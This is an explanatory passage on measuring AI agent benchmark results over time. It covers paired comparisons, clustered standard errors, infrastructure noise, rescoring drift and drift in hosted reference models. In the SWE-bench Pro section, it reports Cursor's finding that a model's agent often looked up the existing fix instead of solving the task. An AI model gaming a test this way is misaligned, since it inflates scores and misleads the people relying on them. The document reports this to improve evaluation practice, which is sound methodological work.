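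Matching results by task can't remove the effect of a change that affected every task during one period. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment in which some conditions ran at least a day apart on a model hosted on its provider's servers. The researchers matched results by task and configuration, but acknowledge this limitation. They didn't repeat the conditions close together in reverse order, which would have shown whether such a change explained the results.

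The team couldn't have alternated the two agents in January, because the new one didn't exist yet. For comparisons over months, a team can keep one agent unchanged as a reference and run it in every round. The old agent was the reference in June. A reference that passes about half the tasks is the most useful, because one that passes 97% can improve by only 3 points if the environment gets easier. The reference also needs about as many runs as the new agent, since the error in its pass rate affects every comparison.

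### Runs that share a cluster or an outage

All the error calculations so far treat runs as independent, but harnesses often run many tasks at once. If ten runs share a machine and its disk slows down, the slowdown may affect all ten, and they then carry less information than ten independent runs. If they always pass or fail together, they count as one run.

Miller gives a correction for grouped data. For paired differences it amounts to

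SE = (1/n) √(Σ D_c²)

where n is the number of tasks. To get D_c for a group c, take each task's difference, subtract the average difference over all tasks, and add up the results within the group.

Suppose the 100 tasks ran in ten batches of ten, with both agents in every batch. The new agent came out three passes ahead in four batches and one behind in the other six, which gives the same net lead of 6 passes. The average lead per batch is 0.6, so D_c is 2.4 in four batches and −1.6 in six:

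SE = √(4 × 2.4² + 6 × 1.6²) / 100 ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points.

Ignoring the batches gave a standard error of 4.7 points. With only ten groups, the team should also multiply the standard error that accounts for batches by about 2.26 instead of 1.96 to get a 95% interval. The interval is then −8 to 20 points, as wide as it was before pairing.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. On another test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. These tests group questions by text rather than runs by machine, so the correction may differ in size for agents. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a separate study by Messing found that the standard errors reported for typical language model tests are 40 to 60%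 too small.

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent results. If a team runs each of 100 tasks five times, it should average each task's five runs and calculate the error from the 100 averages, not from all 500 runs.

No formula can rescue a test in which all of one agent's runs share the same bad afternoon. The old agent may have made 100 runs in January, but if they all took place on one day, the team has only one sample of January's conditions. Suppose conditions typically move scores by 4 points from day to day. The standard error of the 12-point environment effect then rises from 7 points to

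√(7² + 4² + 4²) = 9 points.

The team can spread its June runs over several days. It can't do that for January any more.

### Measured effects with the agent held fixed

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much infrastructure affects agents' scores. Anthropic runs Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, on a Kubernetes cluster. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of pod errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, whereas the leaderboard's provider tolerates brief excesses.

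The engineers then kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six resource settings:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

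Tripling the resource limit removed most infrastructure errors but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, extra resources made the tasks easier. In one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they write any solution code, while others use Python's standard library for the mathematics and need much less memory. The limit therefore favors some models over others, which is an interaction between the model and the environment. Anthropic saw scores rise with resources for several of its models, by different amounts.

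On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations match. It also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this. The experiments changed a setting on purpose, so they show how much a hidden change could affect scores, but not how often one happens.

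Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, measured a larger effect on SWE-bench Pro. It found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs, the agent had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the git history, restricted internet access and tested two models again:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
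| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |
| Opus's lead | 12.4 | 19.0 | +6.6 |

Composer's score fell 6.6 points more than Opus's after the same change, so a correction based on Opus's loss would have left Composer's score too high. Opus lost far less than 63% of its successes, which suggests that it could solve many of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Small experiments can make an interaction between agent and environment look more certain than it is. Gupta tested two types of agent, each at two levels of tool failure. Failures lowered the score of ReAct, the simpler type, by 7.5 points and the score of Reflexion, which reviews its own mistakes, by 10 points. Gupta suggests that self-review may amplify the effect of failures. But each score came from 120 runs on 20 tasks, so the 2.5-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 6 points even if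 the runs were independent.

An experiment can also show how an environment lowers scores. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the same agents in a full simulated company and in smaller environments built around each task. The agents did better in the smaller environments on seven of eight tasks because they found the evidence they needed more often. They failed 175 checks in the full company because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environments. When they did find it, they passed similar shares of checks in both settings, 84.2% in the full company and 82.7% in the smaller environments.

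### Rescoring old answers

Rescoring January's saved answers in June costs less than rerunning the old agent, but it doesn't show how that agent would perform in June. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product, and check the agents' claims against the web pages they cite. They scored one fixed set of answers three times. The average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The agent can't have caused the decline, because it didn't run again. The scorer's randomness can't explain the decline either, because repeated scoring of another fixed set varied by less than a percentage point.

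Huang and colleagues reran three agents 30 days apart, scored the new answers promptly, and found no systematic decline. This is probably because a rerun agent reads the new prices, whereas a saved answer still contains the old ones. If the team had rescored January's answers to estimate E, it would have attributed to the environment a loss that its agent might not have had.

The scoring software can change too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports the effect of using newer code to rescore saved runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points on airline tasks and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks. The newer code applied different criteria or rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools.

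### When the reference agent changes

The comparison between January and June works only if the old agent has not changed. A provider can change a hosted model, or the software that serves it, without changing the model's name. The 12-point loss would then reflect both that change and the change in the environment, and the new agent's 6-point lead would be over a weakened version of the old agent.

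A team's release records may not account for every change in an agent's performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent used for interviews and found that its performance also changed when no release was recorded. The mix of human reviewers also changed, which hid a real improvement until the researchers adjusted for the reviewer mix.

A model whose weights the team stores and runs itself is a safer reference, provided the team also keeps the serving software and hardware the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models this way. But a change in the environment may affect a stored model differently from a hosted one. If the hosted reference loses 12 points and the stored one loses 4, the other 8 could come from drift in the hosted model or from the environment affecting the two models differently.

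To check for drift directly, the team can test the hosted model without the environment. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a suitable design, which a team could adapt as follows:

1. In January, ask the model a fixed set of questions that need no tools, and save two separate sets of answers.
2. Compare the two January sets to see how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.
3. Decide how large a difference would count as drift.
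4. In June, ask the same questions and compare the answers with January's, question by question.

If the team also includes a model it knows is different, it can check that the questions can detect a change. The questions may still miss a change that appears only in long tasks with tools, so a stored model remains useful as a second reference.
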